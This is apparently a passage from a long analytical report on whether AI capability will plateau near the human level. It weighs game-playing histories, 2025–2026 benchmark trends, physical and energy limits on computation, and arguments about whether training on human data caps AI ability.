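Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power spent on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that algorithms for classifying ImageNet pictures have become about three times as efficient each year. If the winning ImageNet programs kept to those trends, their effective compute grew by a little over three orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2015. The chess climb took seven times as many years as the ImageNet one, but perhaps only twice as many orders of magnitude of effective compute. Most of the difference in years therefore comes from how slowly the effective compute behind chess programs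 grew.

### Progress beyond the best human

Chess programs' ratings kept rising past 2900, near where they should have flattened if something about the human level slows machines down. The best program gained about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, 58 a year from 1984 to 2006, when it reached about 2900, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when it stood at 3558. Against a program with that rating, the rating formula gives Carlsen at his peak an expected score of 2%. This figure is rough because the machine and human ratings come from different pools of opponents.

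Go programs improved faster than chess programs. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the top-ranked player in May. Under the Elo formula, that result implies a gap of about 360 points, more than half of what chess programs gained in the fourteen years after they surpassed humans. The true gap may be smaller, because games between two versions of one program are an imperfect measure of their strength against other opponents.

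Progress in draughts ended because programs reached perfect play, a limit unrelated to human ability. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw, and worked out how to play it. A program that always draws against perfect opponents can improve only by beating weaker ones more often. ImageNet scores kept rising after 2015, but more slowly. With an error rate under 5%, there was little left to gain, so the slowdown could equally be due to the limits of the test or those of the machines.

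These histories count against the idea that designers cannot take a machine much beyond their own level. People who could never have reached a chess rating of 2900 built programs rated 3500. But chess games have undisputed results, which makes every change to a program easy to test, and designers of general AI may lack that advantage.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Current systems are too general for anyone to date their progress with one rating. The most quoted measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times people with relevant expertise on each task, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put it at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5,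 released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May the best models had reached sixteen hours, beyond which METR considered its tasks an unreliable measure.

METR added much longer tasks to the set for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which it published on 20 November. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has a horizon of about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about eleven times GPT-5's horizon thirteen months earlier, which fits that doubling time, though METR measured the two models on different tasks.

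In the same update, METR found that people were still ahead on work without a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure at designing tests matters more here because designing tests is part of AI research, where gains can lead to further gains.

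A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not whether its work is as good as the best expert's. A forty-hour horizon means that a model completes half of the tasks that take an expert a week. A system whose work never got better than a competent professional's could still reach longer and longer horizons by making fewer mistakes and keeping track of longer projects. So horizons could keep doubling for years even if the quality of AI work plateaued at human level.

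Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes the benchmark as a test of software engineering, although people use it to predict when AI will replace knowledge workers in general. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tasks a computer can mark are tidier than the ones people face in their jobs. He compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds far shorter horizons there. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to expect AI to reach human level across most tasks later. It is weaker evidence of a plateau, since the internal horizon was still growing.

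The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. In Epoch's tables, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year, close to the 15 a year that Epoch found for the period after April 2024, so progress among released models was steady. The index compares models only with one another, so a score of 167 can't be used to place a model in the human range.

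Unreleased models may be improving faster. METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up on the benchmark index was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself, with much uncertainty. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is hard to see in the released models alone. Outsiders cannot check the finding well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025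 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

AI scores on two harder tests rose from near zero to nearly 100% within about a year. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original fifty problems. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated.

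ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, recorded a best score of 0.5% for the leading models at the launch in March 2026, 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra got that score with the standard harness (the software through which a model acts), which is the same for every developer. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. On the standard harness, a model that could solve nearly all of a set of research mathematics problems was still well below people at learning a new game.

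### What the scores can show

A test with a maximum score of 100% can't measure ability beyond what that score requires. A system just able to solve all 43 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 would get the same score as one far better than any living mathematician. Scores on such a test must level off as they approach 100%, even if the systems keep improving, and this can be mistaken for a plateau in ability. Elo ratings have no such cap, because each new program becomes an opponent for the next. Open problems in mathematics don't have one either, and AI has now solved some of them.

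Human judgement can set a lower cap on measured performance without anyone noticing. The studies of diabetic eye disease use the pooled opinion of a panel of experts as the correct answer, so a program would lose marks for detecting a real sign of disease that the panel had missed. Programs can outscore a single doctor on this measure, and did, but they cannot outscore the panel.

Many comparisons also represent the human range by a single level of performance. Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans* lists the years when AI matched human performance on well-known datasets, including 2017 for speech recognition and 2018 for reading comprehension. These dates don't show how long AI took to get from an ordinary person's score to the best human score.

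These charts can also show whether progress is slowing or accelerating only if every step on their scales is the same size, as every degree Celsius is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. The objection is sound, and it applies both to those who infer a plateau from a flattening curve and to those who infer an explosion from a steepening one.

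Passing the best human at one task doesn't show that AI will pass human level in general capability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses Ray Kurzweil, who says narrow AI matches or beats people at particular functions but ranks it below them because it can do so few things. Chess programs have shown that human level is no barrier in chess, but it could still be one in work where nobody can quickly tell good from bad, such as choosing which research question to pursue. METR found that models lag behind people on this kind of work.

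A steady trend is also weaker evidence against a plateau than it seems. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems usually ends up S-shaped because frictions slow it. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, at first looks almost exactly like exponential growth. The percentage by which it falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so at a fifth of the ceiling it is a fifth too low. METR's correction in March moved some horizons by that much. Suppose horizons were on such a curve, with a ceiling of five working weeks. With today's best at one week, the shortfall would be no larger than that correction and hard to detect. On the exponential trend, models would reach five weeks in under nine months. An unbroken trend shows that AI had not slowed noticeably by the last measurement, but it can't rule out a ceiling at a nearby level until AI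 has passed that level.

### Narrow or wide

The main evidence for a wide human range comes from board games, but AI Impacts also cites differences in performance between people. In one laboratory study, the top scientists were often ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero, while another scored 100. AI Impacts admits that such gaps may be due in large part to training or to a mixture of separate skills, and that general intelligence may behave differently from board games.

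In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, the blogger tickybob (2025) uses a toy model to argue that the human range is narrow when measured in orders of magnitude of compute. The model starts from the number of neurons in the cortex, which varies between people with a standard deviation of up to 17%. Brain size accounts for about 5% of the variance in intelligence test scores. For size to account for all of it, the standard deviation would have to be √(1/0.05), or about 4.5, times larger, or 76%. The most extreme of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, and so would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about six, times the median number of effective neurons. A language model with six times as many parameters needs about 36 times the training compute. By this estimate, about 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute separate the median human from a historic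 genius.

The result depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, which, with a standard deviation of 76% of the mean, gives about 9% of people fewer than zero neurons. One commenter suggested that the factors behind intelligence might multiply rather than add, which would produce a long upper tail and no negative values. With the same relative spread, the genius would then have about 80 times the median number of neurons, and the gap would grow to 3.8 orders of magnitude. Another commenter objected that intelligence depends mostly on how neurons connect, not on how many there are, and compared this to a language model, which has the same number of parameters before and after training.

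The chess estimate, also from an average player to a champion, is five to eight orders of magnitude, well above either figure. Chess may exaggerate the width of the human range because champions train so much, but so do the best surgeons, lawyers and mathematicians, and a human-level plateau concerns people like them. ImageNet supports a narrower range of about three orders, though its standard for top human performance is weak. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 have risen fast, which seems to support a very narrow range, since a year of growth at the present rate is only one order. But the rise reflects the narrow range of difficulty in the tests at least as much as a narrow range of human ability. Test designers choose problems that current models cannot solve, often of similar difficulty, so a small gain in ability can let a model solve most of them at once.

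It seems reasonable to put the range from ordinary to best at two to eight orders of magnitude, with the upper half more likely for work that takes long training. The yearly model, with its invented 5% chance of a stop each year and growth of one order a year, then gives a probability of about 10% to 33% that AI stops inside the range. At that rate of growth, AI would cross even eight orders in eight years. If growth fell to 0.18 orders a year, the figure for better hardware alone, two orders would take eleven years and eight would take 44, so if the range is wide, AI could spend decades within it without stopping.

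## Whether minds far better than ours are possible

The yearly model assumes that minds at least somewhat better than the best human ones are possible. If the best living people already thought about as well as anything can, AI would stop near their level however fast its computing power grew. The usual reason for thinking better minds are possible is that the human brain had to meet demands unrelated to thinking well. It had to fit in a skull, pass through a pelvis at birth and run on the food people could hunt or gather.

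### What held the brain back

*Plenty of Room Above Us* cites no biology for its claim that the birth canal limits human brain size. Most of the brain's growth happens after birth, so a narrow pelvis limits the size of a newborn's head more than an adult's. Adult head size is also limited because the body has to carry the head's weight. Neither limit applies to machines, which can be as large as a building.

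A bigger brain isn't necessarily a better one. A sperm whale's brain weighs more than five times as much as a person's. *Beyond scaling* (2026), a paper on how brains differ between groups of animals, gives part of the reason. As a brain grows, the resources needed to connect its neurons increase faster than those needed for the computing they do. Rodents avoid the problem by staying small, and primates by giving a smaller share of their neurons long-range connections. *Beyond scaling* finds a similar problem in the transformer, the design behind most language models. A standard transformer compares every word in a text with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. Machines still face this constraint, but they can devote far more resources to connections than an animal can.

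The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, according to *Information Thermodynamics* (2024), and its consumption rises in proportion to the number of neurons. Twenty watts is about 410 kilocalories a day, a fifth of an adult's diet. Natural selection would stop favoring more neurons once the benefit of adding another no longer outweighed the need for extra food, which could happen long before more neurons stopped improving thought. Scarce energy also limits how well each neuron works. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, calls neurons "low energy density devices" and explains that this restricts how much information they can carry and how cleanly.

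Neurons are also slow. *Plenty of Room Above Us* estimates that the brain can't quickly perform any computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in a row. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for long division. But a person with pencil and paper can take as many steps as the problem needs. Slow neurons therefore mainly delay our answers, except on problems that would take more than a lifetime or are too large to hold in mind.

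As Bostrom argued, our species is so young that natural selection is unlikely to have already brought its intelligence to a peak. Differences between people are more direct evidence that the ordinary brain falls short of what human biology allows. The best mathematicians have the same kind of neurons as everyone else, have skulls of about the same size, and eat the same food. This shows that a mind can be better than the average person's, but not that it can be better than the best mathematician's. For that, we need some reason to think that machines can have advantages that no brain has.

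### What machines can have that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with computing power. The human range is defined by the quality of thought, not its speed, so for a plateau it matters whether an advantage makes thought better or only faster and more plentiful. Genewein and colleagues do not sort their list this way, so the last column is an inference from their descriptions.

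| Advantage | What it adds | Does it make thought better? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Speed | Only if a task needs more material than a person could read in a lifetime |
| Faster processing | Speed, or more attempts in the same time | Somewhat, with diminishing returns |
| Larger working memory and better recall | Capacity | Yes |
| Moving between machines | Access to better hardware | Not by itself |
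| Exact copying, memories included | Numbers | Not for the single copy |
| Sharing experience between copies | Experience | Yes, if lack of experience is what holds people back |

Larger working memory is the strongest candidate for improving the quality of thought. People can hold only a few items in mind, so they break a long argument into pieces and trust each piece once they have checked it. A system that keeps a whole proof or program in view can detect contradictions between pages written months apart. Extra processing helps less. A language model can improve its answer by working on it for longer, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that today's models soon stop benefiting.

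Copies of an AI system can share experience, which gives each one more practice than any person could get. A surgeon may perform ten thousand operations in a career, while a thousand copies of a surgical system could each learn from all the others' operations. Identical copies can even share the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. But Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of someone else's decisions may not contain what a learner needs. For example, a trainee who saw a doctor's prescriptions but never the patients would learn little about when to prescribe.

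Machines may also understand intuitively some material that people can grasp only indirectly. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which they credit with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. This advantage in quality is so far a narrow one.

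Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that high bandwidth, the ability to take in and give out information quickly, could be a handicap. People communicate very slowly compared with how much their brains process, so they have to build compact models of the world and of one another to predict, plan and communicate. A machine that can take in a whole library may never need to build such models. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give AI models a grasp of human abstractions, but they aren't sure that this is enough.

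### How far away the known limits are

Nothing travels faster than light, so signals will take a long time to cross a mind that is too large. A nerve signal travelling at 75 metres per second takes about two milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so a signal could cross a machine the size of a country as quickly as it crosses a brain. The limit becomes serious for something like a "Dyson brain", a computer built around a star, which *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) uses as its extreme case. A signal would take over sixteen minutes to cross one as wide as the Earth's orbit.

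Computing also costs energy. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that one switching operation in a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or about 3,500 times the minimum. It also estimates that the brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, and that a calculation on N-digit binary numbers loses between N and N log N bits, which is 32 to 160 bits for 32 digits. A device working exactly at Landauer's limit could then do the brain's calculations on about 0.001 to 0.005 watts.

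The limit on how much a given amount of matter can compute is even more remote. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's figure for one kilogram, about 10⁵¹ operations per second on 10³¹ bits. Lloyd assumes that all the mass turns into energy, so nobody should expect to build this computer, but its speed would be 35 orders of magnitude above that estimate for the brain.

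Mathematics sets limits too. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. As far as anyone knows, these results apply to people as much as to machines. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, and has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce. If he is wrong, people and machines face the same limits, but the theorems don't show that either is close to them.

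Other problems are solvable in principle but become harder very quickly as they grow. If every extra item in a puzzle doubles the work, a machine a million times as fast as a person can handle only twenty more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Genewein and colleagues point out that such results often describe the worst case, and that good approximations can take far less computation. Chess programs play far better than any person, even though no machine will play provably perfect chess, since the number of possible games is too large to search.

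Some limits on performance do lie near the human level, but on tasks that people already do almost perfectly. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the solved game of draughts as an example. Few people would say that we do science or engineering almost perfectly.

Yampolskiy was answering the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who doubts that we can conclude much from the absence of a known limit. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, but equally little reason to think that the limit is far beyond us. He suggests that limits may emerge from the complexity of intelligence, and compares them to Dunbar's number, a cap of 100 to 250 on the stable relationships in a human group. The comparison gives him little support, because Dunbar's number comes from a correlation between brain size and group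 size in primates. It therefore suggests a limit on brains of a given size, which a larger brain could exceed.

His general point is sound, however. The physical limits restrict how much computing a mind can do, but no known law relates the amount of computing to the quality of thought. Thirty-five spare orders of magnitude would be of little use if the benefits ran out after two. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approach AIXI, the ideal agent behind the universal measure of intelligence, and that are certain to improve as they get more computing power, so in principle nothing stops them at our level. But the resources that the simplest versions need for each equal gain grow so quickly that nobody could run these algorithms far enough to matter.

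### Whether the brain is already near its best

Evolution has had over half a billion years to tune nervous systems, and it may have left little to improve. Ma and Guo (2026) make a bold claim of this kind in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. From simulations of small spheres of neurons, they estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) a second, about as many as 78,000 modern graphics processors. They calculate that it uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle requires for this work. That is an efficiency of 79%, about 100 million times that of the latest chips.

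The result depends heavily on the assumed number of operations. With the 10¹⁶ operations a second in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, the same method would give an efficiency of about 0.13%. The unit is also doubtful. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) warns that expressing a nervous system's work in floating-point operations is at least not trivial, and may simply mismeasure it.

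*Brain activity and cognition* (2015), however, reports measurements on living neurons in which a blowfly's visual system uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, some 17 million times Landauer's minimum. It explains that nervous systems compute with units much larger than molecules, and that redundancy and noise reduce their efficiency further. The review still considers neurons much more efficient than modern computers. This need not contradict the figure of 10⁻¹⁷ joules for a computer's switch, because flipping one switch is only a small part of processing a useful bit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accepts such comparisons only if they state what belongs to the system and which energy use is counted. The brain is probably very good for something that runs on 20 watts, but these figures can't show how close it is to the best possible.

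Even if the human brain were the best possible mind that runs on 20 watts, that would not limit what a mind could do with 20 megawatts. The supercomputer Frontier draws 21 megawatts, about a million times as much as a brain. At the brain's efficiency, that could power a million times as many neurons. Even if the power needed to connect neurons rose with the square of their number, it could support a network a thousand times as large as the brain.

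Existing chips are far less efficient, so Frontier itself falls well short of this. It performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is a quarter of a brain on Ma and Guo's estimate and about 170 brains on the lower one. But the budget is still growing. Shah and colleagues cite a projection that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 graphics processors. If Ma and Guo's "modern" processors are about as fast as an H100, that is about 1,300 brains even on their estimate.

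*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. The argument assumes present-day semiconductor technology, and the paper does not claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle. A shortage of energy would stop AI at human level only if human-level systems already used most of the energy that anyone could provide.

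A mind's efficiency also depends on how much thinking it gets from each operation. The brain is clearly inefficient at some tasks, such as multiplication, which takes trillions of synaptic firings in Yudkowsky's example. It may be much harder to beat at abilities that natural selection favoured for a long time, such as vision and guessing what other people want.

### Google DeepMind's two positions

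In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind adopted a "no human ceiling" assumption, that AI capability will not stop rising when it matches the most capable human at a given task. They wrote that they "do not see any fundamental blockers" at that level under the current paradigm. In support, they argued that AI is already superhuman at several tasks, such as Go and predicting protein structures, and that systems are becoming more general. They also looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at parity with the best humans and found none.

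They call their evidence for the last claim "somewhat anecdotal", and a failed search is weak evidence unless we know how thorough it was. They add that many superhuman systems work very differently from people, so human abilities need not limit them, and that more computing power has so far brought more capability. The first reason is stronger for a program that learned Go by playing itself than for a language model that learned from human writing.

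Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the paper's section on assumptions, discussed it in 2025 on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. When Filan asked whether the assumption was that AI can be more capable than humans, Albanie agreed and gave no further argument. He said more about the "current paradigm", by which he means learning and search that use growing computing power. Replacing the transformer would not end this paradigm, but simulating human brains would. On this reading, the claim that no blocker exists covers almost every method of machine learning, which makes it easier to believe but less informative about whether the successors of today's language models will stall. The assumption is also a basis for planning, and for that purpose Shah and colleagues need only treat more-than-human AI as a serious possibility, because a safety plan should cover a danger whether its chance is 20% or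 90%.

Genewein and colleagues come closer to a forecast in their 2026 report, where they judge a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, at least for AI collectives. Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both documents, so the report is not independent support for the view of Shah and colleagues. The claims also differ, because Shah and colleagues compare AI with the best human at each task, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with the median human and commit themselves only about groups of AI systems.

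The qualification leaves open that a single system might never get far beyond human level. Genewein and colleagues consider this case and explain why more computing power might not help. Every practical system has built-in assumptions that help it learn efficiently but can also limit what it learns. Only new ideas can get a system past that limit, so it would stop improving if research stalled.

Copying, speed and shared experience all make a group stronger, so the six advantages support the forecast about collectives better than they would support one about individuals. The report by Genewein and colleagues therefore does not rule out a human-level plateau for a single running instance, and it describes how an instance could get stuck there by learning its concepts from people.

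## Whether learning from people holds AI at the human level

Today's language models learn mostly from what people have written. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a question, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For several years the scores came mainly from people who compared two answers and picked the better one.

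The best reason to think AI might stop near the human level is that human writing may teach it enough to reach that level but not to exceed it. This argument is based on how present systems work, so it doesn't assume that AI would stop there by coincidence. It combines three claims that need separate answers. The imitation limit is the claim that a system trained to copy people can't outperform them. The abstraction barrier is the claim that AI can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones. The evaluation problem is the claim that training stops helping once people can no longer tell better work from worse.

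### Predicting text is harder than writing it

The argument for an imitation limit is that a student who only copies the teacher won't surpass the teacher. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disputed it in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a model has to understand the reality that led people to write a text, including their thoughts and feelings, to predict the next word well. A model with that understanding could extrapolate and give a good answer when asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists.

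Yudkowsky made a related point the same year in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Predicting text can be harder than writing it, because a predictor has to anticipate every author, often with less information than the author had. For example, someone can pick the primes 89 and 97, multiply them in a few seconds, and write that 8,633 is their product. A model that reads from left to right receives 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With primes of several hundred digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, which record laboratory outcomes that the scientists themselves often couldn't have predicted.

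So the training objective doesn't stop at the human level, but this doesn't show how close training will bring a model to perfect prediction. For example, products of large primes make up a minute share of all text, so learning to factor them would barely improve a model's predictions. Even a perfect predictor wouldn't always produce the best work it could. If a text begins like a weak student's essay, the most likely continuation includes a weak student's mistakes, and the model will write them even if it could do better. Developers therefore need some way to get the better answer from the model.

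### What a crowd of weak players can teach

One way a model can do better than the people it learns from is to average their choices. People make different mistakes, and the model can choose what most of them would do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks to predict moves in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned a probability for each possible move. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly a network prefers the likeliest ones:

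$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the learned probability of move $a$, and the sum runs over all possible moves. In a position where 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide equally among three bad ones, the network at a temperature of 1 copies the players and finds the best move 40% of the time. That share rises to 57% at a temperature of 0.5 and to more than 99% at 0.1.

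At temperatures near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points higher can expect to score about 95% of the points, so the first network far exceeded the level of the players it imitated. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 was not clearly stronger than those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the data, because averaging helps only if the players' mistakes differ.

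If 40% of players fall into the same trap and 30% see through it, a network trained on their games falls into it every time at low temperature. Such shared mistakes matter most at the top of the human range. A crowd of competent physicists can correct one another's algebra, but in 1904 a majority of them would have rejected special relativity. Averaging can probably make a model better than most of the people it learned from, and it can remove the careless errors of the best ones, but it can't supply an idea that none of them had.

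### Signals that do not come from people

A system can get such ideas from trial and error if something other than a person scores the attempts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes the classic case, AlphaGo Zero. Its network took a board position and gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move in training, the program searched 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and usually chose a better move than the network's first choice. After the game, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and the actual result, so the network could guide a better search in later games.

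AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day.

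Genewein and colleagues see a similar loop in language models. Developers can train the next model to immediately give the better answers that the current model reaches only by working longer. This requires a way to tell which answers are better. In some fields a program can do this by comparing the answer to a sum with the known one, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof line by line. Rewards based on such checks don't depend on the skill of the person who set the task. According to Genewein and colleagues, the training stages after pretraining, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun over the last year to match and exceed pretraining in the amount of computation they use.

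Whether this training adds new abilities is a matter of dispute. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The base model is the one before reinforcement learning. They let each model try every problem up to hundreds of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. A model that succeeds on a fraction $p$ of its attempts then solves the problem within $k$ attempts with probability

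$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The models trained with checkable rewards did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given many. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but also makes it lose some others. If this were generally true, checkable rewards would make a model more reliable at what it learned from people without taking it beyond that.

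Several replies weaken that conclusion. A model that tries a problem 128 times may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hard cases by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) instead counted only answers whose reasoning another model judged sound, and found that the trained models kept their lead over the base models. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of task. It learned to solve some puzzles that the base model had failed on every attempt.

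AlphaGo Zero also learned nothing new by this standard if enough attempts are allowed, because a player who chooses random legal moves will eventually play a perfect game of Go. The standard should be what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will produce the whole proof in about 36% of attempts.

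The result of Yue and colleagues does point to a real weakness of reinforcement learning. It can only reward successes that the model happens to produce, so a model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from it. In Go, the model can play against itself, so the difficulty rises as it improves. In other domains, someone has to supply problems just beyond what the model can reliably solve.

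### New concepts

None of this rules out the abstraction barrier, because a model could find proofs that no person would find and still build every one from human ideas. Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation only manipulates symbols and that only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. On this view, people made those connections and models inherit them, so any superhuman ability a model has may come from speed and memory alone. Genewein and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores may be rising so fast because models are mastering what people have already worked out.

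They illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but no person of 1650 could have done it either. It took a whole society more than two centuries, with much better telescopes and many experiments. The example compares one model with a civilisation. A fairer question is whether the model could take a single step, such as from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to gravitation, which hardly any human managed. It is normal for a person never to form an important new concept, so a model that failed would still be within the human range, but its failure would not show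 that it was stuck there.

Nobody can run the experiment as described, because far too little text survives from before Newton. The closest substitute is a language model trained only on historical text up to a later date. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere built a family of these models, Ranke-4B, with 4 billion parameters and 80 billion words and word fragments of training text. The earliest version was trained on nothing written after 1913, two years before general relativity. They made it for historians, and it would be a poor test of the barrier because models of that size can't do original physics even when trained on modern text, so a failure could be due to size alone.

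The philosophical part of Lerchner's argument is the weaker part. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard opening patterns that Go players had worked out over centuries, and later played new variations more often, without any experience in Lerchner's sense. If a useful pattern that simplifies a problem counts as a concept, computation alone can discover concepts. A defender can reply that people had already turned Go into symbols, with 361 points and exact rules, whereas scientists have to work out for themselves what to pay attention to.

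In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) describe the barrier in terms of concepts rather than experience. They argue that a model that perfectly imitates human text uses human concepts, and won't move beyond them unless its design strongly favours others. To adopt a new concept, it needs evidence that the concept fits reality, which contact with the world can provide but more text of the same kind can't. The barrier therefore applies to training by imitation, and other methods can get round it. Their proposed remedy is less convincing. They favour training AI in commercial supply networks, where it can learn from whether a payment clears or a shipment arrives, but it is hard to see how such outcomes would teach a model about physics. Both also work for Alibaba, which runs such networks.

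If new concepts have to come from the world, finding them takes time. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. An AI can propose a biological mechanism in seconds, but testing it in cells means waiting for them to grow. Learning a concept is also easier than discovering it. Plenty of twelve-year-olds learn calculus, which took some of the best minds in history to invent. So far, AI has learned from what people had already worked out. Once it has learned what people know, its progress could slow to the pace of experiments.

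Growth would then be slow, but it would not stop. In the yearly model, this lowers *g*, the growth in effective compute, or at least reduces the gain from each order of magnitude. The thirty-year test for a plateau would then be easier to meet than it looks, because people can read what machines discover. A machine that forms a new concept is ahead of the best scientists only until they learn it. If discoveries arrive at the pace of experiments, people may keep up for quite a while.

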